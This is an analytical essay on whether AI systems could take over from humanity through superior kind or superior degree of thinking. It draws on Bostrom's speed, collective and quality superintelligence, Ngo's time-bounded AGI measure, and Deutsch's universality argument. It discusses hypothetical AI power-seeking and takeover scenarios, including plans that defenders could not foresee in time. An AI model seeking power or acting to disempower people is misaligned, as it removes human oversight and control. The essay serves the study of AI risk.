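# Whether the danger of a powerful AI depends on its being better than humans in kind or only in degree

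## Takeover capability and the ways a machine can surpass people

Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what sort of superiority would let machines take control of the world from people. Some think an AI would need ideas that no human could reach. Others think ordinary expert thinking would be enough if the AI did a lot of it quickly. An AI differs from people in degree, or quantitatively, if it does the same sort of thinking with more speed, copies, memory or stamina. The difference is one of kind, or qualitative, if people could not make up for the AI's advantage with more time, more staff or better equipment.

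Two hypothetical AI systems could each defeat humanity. The first consists of a hundred million copies of an ordinary expert. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, has calculated a number of the same order. No copy ever has a thought that would surprise a good human specialist. The copies win because they share what they learn, never sleep, and outnumber any staff people can put to work against them. The second system is a single strategist with a plan that no human would have thought of, and that its victims may not understand even afterwards.

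The case assumes that both the copied expert and the strategist would win, which is the point most in doubt. On that assumption, the strategist is no more dangerous, because people who have lost everything have little reason to care what sort of thinking beat them. A common reply therefore dismisses the distinction between the two systems as a distraction. But how worried to be, and how soon, depends on how likely each system is to exist and how numerous or clever it would have to be to beat people who were trying to stop it. The answers may differ a good deal between the two.

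### Capability, motive and opportunity

In a takeover, AI systems permanently remove humanity's control over its own future by killing people, confining them or leaving them without power. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes takeover from two other ways of losing power to AI. A group of humans might use AI to seize control for themselves, or the spread of AI might make the world too complex for anyone to steer.

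Bales also distinguishes three harms that people might suffer. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do. Under incapacitation, people can no longer find food and shelter, form friendships or otherwise build a decent life. Under disenfranchisement, humans lose their influence over the course of civilisation, so that neither an electorate nor even a human dictator decides where it goes. A takeover amounts to permanent disenfranchisement, whether or not people are also dominated or incapacitated. An AI that wrecked a power grid or stole a billion dollars would not, by that alone, have taken over. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would take extremely strong AI systems, and that the case for expecting such systems is so far only speculative.

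Takeover capability is the ability to carry out a takeover against human resistance, whatever the system's motives. Ability is distinct from motive and opportunity. A locksmith can open most front doors, but to burgle a house he would also have to want to, and would need a time when nobody was watching. An AI's opportunity consists of what people have put within its reach, such as networks, money, laboratories and weapons. Bales's sketch of how AI systems might seize power combines ability with opportunity. The systems outperform humans in many domains, outnumber them, and are already part of military and economic systems because people installed them there. The capability threshold is the least ability that would suffice for takeover given the defences in place. Good defences raise this threshold and careless delegation lowers it, so it does not correspond to a fixed level of intelligence.

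The dispute over kind and degree is about capability. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out the usual argument for catastrophe in five premises, which show where the dispute belongs:

1. Sufficiently powerful systems that pursue goals will become feasible and affordable.
2. Systems with the goals their makers intended will be much harder to build than systems that lack those goals and still look attractive to deploy.
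3. Some of the badly aimed systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
4. The problem will grow until humanity is wholly without power.
5. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, one that ruins humanity's long-term prospects.

Even someone certain that every future AI would be benevolent could ask how powerful "sufficiently powerful" is and what would carry the problem to premise 4, because these are questions about capability. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that humans could end up permanently disempowered if power-seeking agents are capable enough "and/or if sufficiently many of such failures occur". His wording covers both one very capable system and a great many less capable ones.

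Estimates of an AI's capability affect predictions about its motives. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic analyses rely heavily on the assumption that the AI could take over very easily and by many routes. Without that assumption, the AI has to weigh a takeover attempt that might fail against whatever it could get by behaving, so an AI that would probably fail has a reason not to try.

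### Three forms of superintelligence

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and he describes three forms it could take. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definitions.

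A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". Bostrom's example, reprinted in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), is a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Bostrom says it would watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours, but a one-metre fall takes about 0.45 seconds, which would seem like just over an hour to the emulation. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

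Physics permits a machine to think ten thousand times faster than a person, according to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both warn of human extinction from AI. The fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second, which is at least ten million times faster. If a machine needed a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one neural spike, it would still think ten thousand times faster. The supplement offers this as an illustration and concedes that scientists have no agreed figure for how many transistors it would take to simulate a neuron's "choice" to fire. The calculation does not estimate the speed of any actual AI system.

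A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many very general domains. Companies, governments and academic fields are weak versions of it, and the hundred million copied experts would be a strong one. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an extract from Bostrom's book, lists several advantages that copies of a program have over human staff. A new copy starts with all the skills of the original, whereas a human child starts with none of its parents' learning. Copies with a common goal avoid most of the quarrels and divided loyalties that slow human organisations. A billion copies could also synchronise their databases so that each knew whatever any of them had learned in the past hour, but only if they stored their knowledge in a common format.

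*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, estimates that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. The estimate multiplies the yearly gains from better hardware (1.5 times), more spending on it (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times). At that rate, one running copy could become a hundred million in eight years and ten billion, more than the number of people alive, in ten. Even if spending stopped growing, the paper projects that the compute cost of a fixed piece of AI work would fall at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in ten years. It also cautions that the number of copies could fall well short of those totals, because stronger models may each need far more computing power and developers may use much of the new capacity for research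 instead of running models.

Bostrom's remaining form, quality superintelligence, is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". No example exists, so he argues from comparisons. Humans can do intellectual work that other animals cannot, and most people can do things that people who lack a particular mental faculty cannot. The AI Impacts extract adds a possible mechanism. Seeing takes an enormous amount of computation, but it feels effortless because the brain has dedicated machinery for it. Nobody has such machinery for engineering, programming or business strategy, so people have to reason through those subjects slowly. A mind that had it might see a flaw in a bridge design as easily as a person recognises a face.

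An old puzzle illustrates the difference between better thinking and faster thinking. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between their front wheels at 15. One way to find how far the fly travels before the wheels meet is to add up its trips. The first is 12 miles and each later one is a fifth of the one before, so the total is 12 × (1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + …) = 12 × 5/4 = 15 miles. It is easier to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, in which the fly covers 15 miles. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on AI that only modestly outdoes people, retells the story that the mathematician John von Neumann gave the answer at once and, when someone supposed that he knew the trick, said that he had simply summed the series. Nobody could have told from his answer and his timing which method he had used. Speed fully made up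 for the missing insight in this case, but it is much less clear whether it would for every problem that matters in a takeover.

### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom compares the three forms by what they can accomplish, and he distinguishes what a system can do as it is from what it could do after building something else. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of his chapter for an online reading group, calls these direct reach and indirect reach.

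The forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach. A collective does best on work that splits into parts, such as searching a million documents or holding a million conversations, and worse where each step depends on the one before. The reading-group summary notes that one person running at ten times normal speed finds a single fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. Collectives also lose time to communication. By the summary's reasoning, a comparable speed superintelligence could do anything a collective could, at least as well, with the possible exception of work that benefits from members who know different things and approach problems differently. The summary questions even this exception, since one fast mind could try different approaches in turn. The direct reach of a quality superintelligence includes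 tasks that humans cannot manage in practice at all.

Bostrom claims that all three forms have the same indirect reach: whatever one can eventually do, the others can too, because each could create the others. A fast enough mind could do the research to design a better one, or to build the computers for many copies of itself. A large collective could do the same, and a quality superintelligence could invent faster hardware. If Bostrom is right, the hundred million experts are dangerous partly because they might build the strategist.

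The claim depends on the assumption that enough ordinary thinking can lead to better thinking, which is close to the very point in dispute. It also leaves out the time needed to build the better mind. A takeover meets resistance, and people might notice the work and stop it. Until the better mind is running, its makers have only their direct reach, so equal indirect reach does not give the three forms equal takeover capability.

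How much the delay matters depends on its length. Bostrom's model of AI progress, which *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, summarises, is a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom considers three speeds for the passage from human-level AI (a system able to do roughly the intellectual work that a skilled person can do from a computer) to superintelligence: minutes to days, months to years, or decades to centuries. He thinks the slowest is the least likely. If the copied experts built the strategist in two days, it would hardly matter to defenders which of the two they had faced at the start. If it took thirty years, defenders would face only copied experts for all that time. The technology writer Kevin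 Kelly has objected that faster thought would not speed up progress very much, because slower processes would soon hold it back, and the summary judges Bostrom's case for a quick passage insufficient. If these objections are right, direct reach will matter most for a long time.

### Better than anyone, or better than everyone

People also use the word "superintelligence" for very different levels of ability. Bostrom's basic definition compares the machine with individual humans, including the best. Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard, requiring a system to be more intelligent and capable than large organisations of people. Bostrom's model of growth extends further, to a single system as capable as all of human civilisation and then to "strong" superintelligence, which far exceeds humanity's combined abilities.

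These levels are separate from the difference between kind and degree. The hundred million copies might together outperform every organisation on Earth even if no single copy outperformed the best human in its field. The strategist might outthink any living person and still produce less in a year than the world's scientists do together. None of the levels coincides with the capability threshold either. Beating the best individual would not be enough for an AI to take over, because it would have many opponents, who hold most of the equipment. But it might not need to beat humanity's combined intellect, because humanity has never combined its intellect against anything, and the AI would have to overcome only the resistance people actually put up.

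### AI systems in 2026 and three positions on takeover

AI systems now finish some projects that would occupy teams of people. Genewein and colleagues list a translation of 500,000 lines of software from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, which an AI found and checked by itself. AI systems have also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, and groups of AI agents hold tournaments between rival biomedical hypotheses. Runs like these are still expensive. A single label such as "human-level" hides how unevenly AI compares with people across skills and how differently it can fail. *Intermediate Superintelligence* observes that computers beat people at multiplication by an enormous factor, whereas at chess they win almost every game but mostly choose openings that human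 players have used for decades. Bales notes that systems that seem superhuman can also fail in ways that no human would.

About what it would take for such systems, or their successors, to defeat humanity, there are three positions to test.

1. **Takeover requires a difference in kind.** If some necessary step is beyond ordinary thinkers, a hundred million of them will fail at it just as one does. *Intermediate Superintelligence* makes the general point that a worker may be unable to do a hard enough task at all, and that a small rise in ability can turn the same task from impossible to straightforward.

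2. **A difference in degree is enough.** The supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares holds that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions may give a decisive advantage, and it mentions speed, copying and freedom from sleep before it comes to any improvement in the quality of thought. Someone who takes this position can agree that the strategist would win too. The claim is that people could lose without ever meeting it.

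3. **Neither is enough.** Thinking of any sort may run into limits that more or better thinking does not remove. An assembly-line worker cannot outpace the line, as *Intermediate Superintelligence* puts it, and the essay raises the possibility that on complex problems humans are already near the point where extra intelligence brings little. Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence seriously, deny that it would be omnipotent. Someone can therefore expect both the copied experts and the strategist to exist one day and still expect people with good defences to hold them off.

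## What a difference in kind would be, and whether humans could face one

Whether an AI's advantage is one of kind depends on how much extra time, staff and equipment people may use to make up for it. A thousand years and every computer on Earth would close many gaps that a week and a laptop would not. Writers who call a future AI "qualitatively smarter" allow different amounts, and some of them mean something else altogether. The phrase has at least four senses:

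1. **Incomprehensible.** The AI grasps something that no human could ever grasp, with any amount of time and any tools.
2. **Infeasible.** The AI does something that no group of humans could do in the time available, though they might manage it eventually.
3. **Unforeseeable.** People defending themselves against the AI cannot predict its plans, or cannot understand them soon enough to respond.
4. **Scale.** The AI is so much faster or larger that the effect looks like a new kind of ability, although the thinking is of a familiar sort.

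Only incomprehensibility concerns the limits of the human mind itself. Infeasibility depends on how much time is available, and unforeseeability depends on what the defenders know. Scale describes where an advantage comes from, so it can cause either infeasibility or unforeseeability.

### Three test cases

The usual example of a difference in kind is a human compared with a chimpanzee. A chess engine is better than a grandmaster, but only at chess. In a third case, a machine produces a mathematical proof that people did not find but can check.

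| Sense | Human against chimpanzee | Chess engine against grandmaster | Proof that people can check but did not find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomprehensible | Apparently yes | Mostly no | No, at least step by step |
| Infeasible | Yes | Yes, on a chess clock | Possibly |
| Unforeseeable | Yes | Yes, before the move | Yes, before publication |
| Scale | Disputed | To a large extent | The proof alone cannot settle it |

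Nobody knows how to teach a chimpanzee quantum theory. A troop of chimpanzees could not build a tranquilliser gun in a thousand years, and would not anticipate one. People disagree about why. Some think a chimpanzee learns in much the same way as a person and lacks only a longer life, more working memory and very patient teachers. Others doubt that any amount of teaching would get an ordinary chimpanzee to do mathematics.

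Scientists have not settled it either. Cantlon (2024) observes that researchers tend to pick the ability they study as the one that made humans special, and that they cannot all be right. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that culture shaped language, writing and music to fit brains that people already had, which makes humans look more different from other apes than their biology warrants. If he is right, even the standard example of a difference in kind owes much to culture that accumulated over many generations, on top of a modest advantage in the brain.

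A grandmaster can follow most of a superhuman chess engine's games afterwards, because the engine is still playing chess. The exceptions include endgame tables, which programs compile by checking every possible line of play with a few pieces left on the board. Some of the resulting wins run to fifty moves without any plan that a player could describe. These wins aren't examples of thought too deep for people, because there may be no explanation beyond the search itself for any human or machine to grasp. Before a game, a grandmaster can be sure that he will lose to the engine, but he can't predict how. If he could predict its every move, he could play those moves himself and would be just as strong.

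Checking a proof can be far easier than finding it. Someone looking for the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 can divide by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and will succeed at the 23rd prime, which is 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A proof that people can check is therefore within their understanding, even if they could not have found it. They may have been able to find it, since perhaps few people tried. A takeover would also be harder to follow than a proof, because whoever publishes a proof wants people to understand it, whereas an attacker hides the plan for as long as that is useful.

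### Ngo's measure of what people can do in time

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a way to quantify infeasibility. He treats artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly human-level AI, as a spectrum. A *t*-AGI does better than most human experts at the majority of cognitive tasks when the experts have only time *t* for each one. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at recognising objects and answering trivia questions, and a one-hour AGI at taking exams and writing short articles. A one-month AGI would have to beat them at founding a startup or making a new scientific discovery, and a one-year AGI at basically everything. Some projects take people longer than a year, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, but Ngo thinks they almost always break up into subtasks that can be done without understanding the whole project.

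Ngo describes systems beyond any one expert by adding the number of people as a second variable. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* humans who work together on a task for time *t*. He usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outdo all of humanity working together for a year.

An incomprehensible mind would be the limiting case, a system that outperforms *n* people working for time *t* however large *n* and *t* become. A (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI need not be incomprehensible, because humanity might match its work in three years. A takeover may also require a far less capable system. To beat a security agency that has a thousand staff and a week to stop an attack, for example, a system would only need to be a (1 week, 1,000)-AGI.

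Ngo sets a time limit for the humans but not for the machine, so a system could qualify for its label by taking ten years to do what people do in one. He also sets aside how much computing power the machine uses, because he expects that a system able to do a task at all could almost always do it with a negligible share of the world's computing power. In a takeover the machine would have deadlines too, and a system that outperforms people only when given more time might fail. The human time limit can also understate what people can do. In the discussion under the post, a critic pointed out that the physicist Edward Witten can answer some questions about string theory in one second because he has spent years on the subject. Defenders who have prepared for years might likewise do much better in a week than *t* = 1 week suggests.

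### Deutsch's argument from universality

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, denies that any kind of mind higher than the human one is possible. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he answers a speculation by the astrophysicist Martin Rees that parts of reality might be as far beyond human brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch's argument runs roughly as follows:

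1. Apart from its limited speed and memory, a brain is a universal computer. With the right program it can carry out any computation that any other computer can.
2. People can extend their speed and memory with aids, from pencil and paper to computers.
3. The world is explicable, so whatever happens in it has an explanation.
4. People with enough speed and memory can understand any explanation that exists, and can come up with it themselves.
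5. Therefore no being could understand something that is closed to people in principle.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which Deutsch defends with a dilemma. Suppose aliens understand something that humans do not. If humans lack only speed or memory, computers can supply both. If no amount of automation would help, Deutsch thinks the aliens' knowledge concerns a realm that only superhumans can explain, and that believing in such a realm is no better than believing in the Greek gods.

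In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch considered whether some concept might need a special piece of brain that humans do not have. He said that piece could only be another computer, connected to the rest of the brain by electrical signals and chemicals. He argued that a device that computed the same signals would do the same job, so someone born without the part of the brain that produces love or mathematical insight could have an artificial one fitted.

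This may well be right, but it is a claim about people with new brain parts. A chimpanzee given new brain parts could pass the test too. Deutsch told Patel that an ape could in principle run a fully human mind after intricate changes to its neurons. Nobody would take that ape as evidence that chimpanzees can understand quantum theory, so a rebuilt human would not be evidence of what people today can understand.

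### Running a program and creating an explanation

The argument uses two kinds of universality that are easy to confuse. Turing universality is the ability to compute whatever any other computer can, given a suitable program. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that has this ability, and mathematicians can prove that such machines are possible in theory. Explanatory universality is the ability to create an explanation of anything that has one. There is no comparable proof that people or any other beings have it.

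Deutsch distinguishes the two. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, recorded by Joseph Walker, he told Pinker, a psychologist, that the computer in his washing machine is universal, because manufacturers now find it cheaper to program a general chip than to build a special circuit. That computer will not discover any laws of physics. Deutsch said that a universal machine comes with almost no knowledge built in. Someone can program it to speak any language, but the hard part is creating the knowledge that goes into the program.

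In the same conversation, Deutsch argued that no program could be more than an AGI, since no program can exceed the computational abilities of a universal Turing machine. But a given program may fall short of that limit. One chess program can beat another in every game even when both run on the same laptop. If the human mind is a program, as Deutsch believes, it might be a mediocre one even if its hardware is as good as any in principle.

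So explanatory universality needs its own support. Besides the dilemma about the supernatural, Deutsch offers an analogy with other "jumps to universality". Some ways of writing numbers have a largest number they can express. A small change to the rules can yield a system that expresses every whole number, after which no further improvement of that sort is possible. Deutsch thinks humans gained the ability to explain through a jump of this kind.

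Critics can use the same example against him. A notation that covers all whole numbers does not automatically cover fractions, and mathematicians have kept extending the idea of number without reaching a final system. A notation is universal only over a stated range. For computers, that range is the set of computable functions, which has an exact definition. "Everything that can be explained" has no such definition, so it is hard to see how anyone could check that human minds cover it.

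Someone can also accept a strong form of computational universality and still ask about new kinds of ability. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Stephen Wolfram asks what qualitatively new capabilities might come with far more connections than the roughly 10^14 in a human brain. He grants that if the question were about computation in general, there would be little to discuss, since by his own principle systems beyond a low threshold are computationally equivalent. But he observes that artificial neural networks seem to have passed one threshold of capability after another as they grew.

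### DragonGod's argument from learning

A pseudonymous writer called DragonGod has put forward a similar case on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing reasoning and AI. DragonGod's argument is about learning, where Deutsch's is mainly about explaining:

1. The human brain seems to be a universal learner, and the only concepts that a person cannot fully grasp are those too large for human working memory.
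2. Pen and paper, a laptop or some other aid can make up for small working memory.
3. So an intelligent person with enough motivation, time and resources can learn to compute anything computable.
4. A concept that no human could ever grasp is therefore probably one that no agent could ever grasp.
5. A shift to universal learning took place somewhere between the honeybee and the human, with complex language, mathematics and abstraction. No further shift lies ahead.

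DragonGod claims that no possible mind is more powerful than the human mind in the way a Turing machine is more powerful than a finite-state machine, which is what a difference in kind would require. A finite-state machine is a simple computer with a fixed number of internal states. It cannot check that the brackets match in every possible formula, because deep enough nesting requires more states than it has, and running it faster does not help. A Turing machine can do the check at any depth because it can keep adding memory.

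In the follow-up post *Are Human Brains Universal*, DragonGod defines the power of a mind as the class of real-world problems that it can learn in a finite time. Other minds could then be more efficient than human ones, but not more powerful. This definition suits the argument, but it sets no limit on how long the learning can take. Two minds could count as equally powerful even if one learned in an afternoon what took the other a billion years.

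DragonGod assumes less about human ability than Deutsch does, since someone who can learn relativity from a good teacher may be unable to invent it. DragonGod concedes that a machine pursuing many trains of thought at once might have an advantage large enough to call qualitative, and that it might solve within a reasonable time problems that would occupy human scientists for centuries. But DragonGod doubts that it could solve problems humans would *never* solve, and suspects that scale would bring less than people expect, because many searches grow exponentially harder.

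### Finite lives and the hand calculation

No brain or laptop has the unlimited memory of a universal Turing machine. Every real computer is technically a finite-state machine with an enormous number of states, and brackets nested deeply enough would defeat any person too. A limit on the amount of memory is therefore also a limit on what someone can think about at all. Defenders of universality answer that people can make more memory whenever they need it, and that the lack of any *fixed* limit is what matters.

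Deutsch concedes that some computations would take longer than the universe will last, such as a large enough case of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. He argues only that limits of time and memory are different from limits on the range of things a computer can do. The distinction is clear in theory, but a calculation shows that it helps little when someone needs an answer by a deadline.

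Suppose all 8 billion people try to reproduce by hand the work of a machine that performs 10^14 operations a second. Each person does one operation a minute, without sleep or mistakes, and passes on the result instantly.

- One second of the machine's work takes 10^14 / (8 × 10^9) = 12,500 minutes, or about 9 days.
- One hour of its work takes 3,600 times as long, which is 45 million minutes, or about 86 years.
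- One day of its work takes about 2,050 years.

These figures also generously assume that the work divides perfectly among 8 billion people. Suppose instead that the machine reaches its speed by doing 100,000 operations at once, a billion times a second, and that each round needs the results of the one before. Only 100,000 people could then work at a time, and they could finish at most one round a minute. A single second of the machine's work would take them a billion minutes, or about 1,900 years.

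The obvious reply is that people would use computers. Deutsch says that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel objected in the interview that people could not expand the speed and memory of their brains so easily. It is also hard to decide what counts as a tool. A person given a protein's chemical sequence cannot work out what shape it will fold into. Even players of Foldit, a computer game about folding proteins, do much worse than AI systems. A biologist can get the shape from one of those systems, but the system has worked it out. If "people with tools" may include people with an AI as good as the one they are up against, then of course they can match it, but the claim is no longer much about people.

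A review on the website Fourmilab extends the idea of a tool even further. It restates Deutsch's claim that humans can in principle explain everything, either by persisting or by building what they need, which could include "perhaps eventually our own intellectually transcendent descendents". On that reading, building a higher kind of mind would count as a human success.

A thought experiment from the debate over DragonGod's argument runs into the same loophole. A person is trapped in a simulated world with eternal youth, unlimited resources and everything humans have ever written. The world has an exit that a superintelligence would notice almost immediately. The prisoner may bring in companions, but nobody cleverer than himself. If universality is true, he should get out eventually. One respondent did not think he could find the exit himself, and proposed to have children and wait until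 chance mutations produced a descendant clever enough to find it. That might work, but it relies on a better mind, which universal learners are not supposed to need.

### Following the steps without understanding

Even if humans can compute anything computable, it does not follow that they can understand it. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. The person gives good answers without knowing what the conversation is about. The 8 billion people in the calculation would be in the same position. After 86 years they would have reproduced an hour of the machine's thinking without error, and none of them would need to know what the machine had been thinking about.

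Deutsch need not disagree, since his claim is about explanations, and he does not think running a program is enough to create one. He also gave Patel an example of understanding without computing. If the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could evaluate, he said, physicists would write it down as *f*(*x*) and study its properties. They could not make certain predictions, but they could still understand the physical world.

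Both examples seem sound, and together they show that a person can compute something without understanding it, or understand it without being able to compute it. This is a problem for any argument that infers what a person can grasp from what they can learn to compute, as DragonGod's does. It also leaves a gap in Deutsch's case, because an explanation might exist and still be too long for one person to hold in mind. People could store it and check each page without anyone seeing why the whole thing works. Deutsch would call this a shortage of memory that adding hardware to the brain would fix, but someone who had to understand a plan within days would not have that hardware.

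### Ants, cats and people who cannot add up a deposit slip

Turing universality requires so little machinery that an ant's nervous system may have it too, given enough extra memory. If universal hardware were enough for understanding, ants might be able to understand quantum theory. DragonGod answers that the ant's hardware may be universal, but its software is not a universal learner. Humans came up with the idea of a universal computer and can learn how one works, but nobody can teach this to an ant.

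The answer deals with the ant, but it makes universality depend on the software, so premises about what brains can compute are not enough to establish it. Software can also be better or worse by degrees. Patel pressed Deutsch on this with the case of a cat that opens a door by climbing onto a worktop and jumping at the handle, without having seen another cat do so. This looks like a guess followed by a test. If the cat has a limited form of creativity, human creativity might be limited too. Deutsch replied that the cat has no creativity, only a genetic program sophisticated enough to cope with surroundings that no cat has met before, and that the same program would lead the next cat to do the same thing. They did not settle the matter. Deutsch could be right, but his reply explains away the sort of behaviour that would count as evidence against him.

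The same difficulty arises among humans. Patel cited a literacy survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of American adults were at the lowest level, unable to do things like total a bank deposit slip. He asked Deutsch whether these people could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that so large a group could not have defective hardware. He compared them with an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to put in the work, and with relatives who quickly learned new languages once they were forced to emigrate. In his view, people who cannot read a driving licence in effect belong to a different culture, and they could learn quantum computing if they first learned a lot of other things.

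Patel was not persuaded. He said that identical twins raised in different families have intelligence test scores that correlate at 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured trait might lead adults to treat both twins alike. In "Contra David Deutsch on AI" (2022), Patel rejects the whole hypothesis, arguing that it cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are not.

If universality is all or nothing, it should begin at some level of human ability, but nobody has said where. Otherwise it is a matter of degree, and a mind could have more of it than the cleverest human. Defenders reply that a person with some impairment does not show that human brains in general fall short, just as a broken laptop does not show that laptops are not universal computers. They also argue that the boundary should lie close to the human range, because the first species to cross it would have started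 building a civilisation soon afterwards. This second argument explains quite well why some people seem to fall short, but it also makes present-day humans roughly the least able universal learners possible, which leaves a great deal of room above them for differences of degree.

In a takeover, it hardly matters whether Deutsch or Patel is right about the cause, because someone who could understand a plan only after twenty years of re-education does not understand it now.

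### Gaps that nobody would notice

People cannot wipe their brains and start again with a new program, as they can with a computer. They may be stuck with built-in habits of thought, such as the innate grammar that the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed or the fixed categories of perception that the philosopher Immanuel Kant described. People can work on a gap in their thinking that they know about, but one that no human could notice would be harder to fix. Such a gap would presumably leave scientists with puzzles they could not solve, but they meet such puzzles anyway, so it is not clear what would reveal the gap.

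Deutsch agrees that no experiment could refute his view, which he calls a philosophical theory. He argues that anyone who asserts a limit has to explain it. Mathematicians, for example, know from a proof that some propositions are undecidable. A warning against pride doesn't establish a limit, and neither does the suggestion that something might be beyond us, which could be made about anything. He told his interviewer, Patel, that nobody could disprove the theory that a robot with a prepared script had replaced Patel a minute earlier.

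This is a convincing argument against believing in any *particular* limit. Rees has not named a truth that human minds cannot reach, and nobody else could be expected to either. But Deutsch holds that there are no such limits at all, and by his own standard he should explain why a mind that evolved on one planet would have no gaps. The analogy with computers does not explain this, because the proof about computers concerns running programs that already exist.

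### What universality leaves open

The argument from universality shows at most that people with unlimited time and unlimited aids could understand any mind, and the objections to it are serious enough that it may not show even that. Still, nobody has produced a clear example of something that one thinker can explain and no human could ever understand. If a case for the danger of AI depends on such thoughts, there is not yet any evidence that they exist.

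In either case, a task can be possible in theory but infeasible in practice. Pinker made this point in Walker's recording when he said that a universal machine could do everything in theory, given an arbitrary amount of time and computing power. Ngo's *t* and *n* specify the limits that "in theory" leaves out. Universality also allows for differences in scale, and Deutsch and DragonGod both expect that machines could have far more speed and memory than brains.

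Deutsch's theory of knowledge suggests that unforeseeable plans are likely. He argued to Pinker that nobody can tell in advance what sort of knowledge a problem will require. Someone asked in 1900 how the world would generate its electricity in 2000 would not have mentioned the properties of the uranium atom, even though scientists had just discovered radioactivity. Physicists later understood nuclear power perfectly well. People can therefore understand an idea once someone explains it, yet have left it out of every plan they drew up beforehand. Defenders need to understand the idea beforehand, and a creative opponent, human or machine, could keep them from doing so.

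*Why I No Longer Find Rationalist AI Safety Arguments* recounts how its writer regarded AI as humanity's greatest threat for about a decade, then gave up that view largely because of Deutsch's work on universality, creativity and knowledge. Universality alone cannot justify so large a change of mind, and Deutsch himself does not treat it as a guarantee of safety. He expects AGIs to be people, with minds of the same kind as ours, and he told Walker and Pinker that the most plausible AGI disaster would be a slave revolt.

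## The reply that the distinction does not matter

Many of the people who answered DragonGod on LessWrong doubted that thoughts humans could never have would make any difference to the danger from AI, and they did not try to name one. One commenter called the contrast between quantitative and qualitative advantages a distraction, since an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity would be equally deadly with either. Another thought it was fair to ask whether an AI could think something that no human would understand in a billion years, but had no idea of the answer and could not think of any practical purpose, including AI risk, for which it mattered.

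The claim about a billion years is the more modest of the two, and it seems right, since defenders may have only days or months to understand an attack. But it only shows that a difference in kind doesn't matter if "in kind" means *incomprehensible*. The commenter who called the whole contrast a distraction also dismissed the question of whether an AI could make plans that people could not match or foresee in time, which bears directly on who would win.

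### How large a difference in degree could be

Others in the discussion argued that a difference in degree could be enormous. One wrote that calling an advantage quantitative "does not make it mostly harmless", and gave the example of an AI that could carry out much more complex plans after cutting its rate of mistakes from 5 per cent to 0.000001 per cent. Suppose that a single mistake at any step ruins a plan. A plan with an even chance of success could then have 13 or 14 steps at the higher rate and about 69 million at the lower one. Real plans leave room to correct mistakes, so the practical gap would be smaller, but the example shows how greater reliability alone could make an infeasible plan feasible.

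The commenter tailcalled made a similar point about breadth. Tailcalled could do adequate software engineering and linear algebra, but knew almost nothing about chemistry, law, political campaigning and many other subjects. Other people know those subjects, but each is ignorant of most of the rest. An AI could be good at all of them at once and combine them in ways no single expert would.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, compared a medieval lord with a technologist making gunpowder. The technologist's lead is not especially large, yet the lord has no idea what is going on. Both have human brains, so the example shows that a plan can be unforeseeable without a difference in kind between the minds. It doesn't show that the technologist would win. He would need saltpetre, sulphur and helpers, and the lord could have him killed before he had made enough powder to matter.

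Another commenter accepted almost everything DragonGod had said about universality, including that general intelligence is something a mind either has or lacks, but still thought the gap between ants and humans was a good guide to the gap in effective power between humans and a superintelligence. The commenter argued that most people and the organisations they run act on habit and rules of thumb most of the time, which would put them at a disadvantage against an opponent that never did.

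Someone then asked DragonGod what practical difference the argument made, such as to predictions about when powerful AI would arrive or to priorities in safety research. They also wondered whether it amounted to a bet that larger AI systems would soon stop bringing much benefit. DragonGod answered that superintelligences would be much less powerful than others seemed to think, and that facing one would be less like being an ant facing a human than like facing a very smart human who thinks faster, recalls better, has a longer attention span and a much larger working memory, and can do more in parallel.

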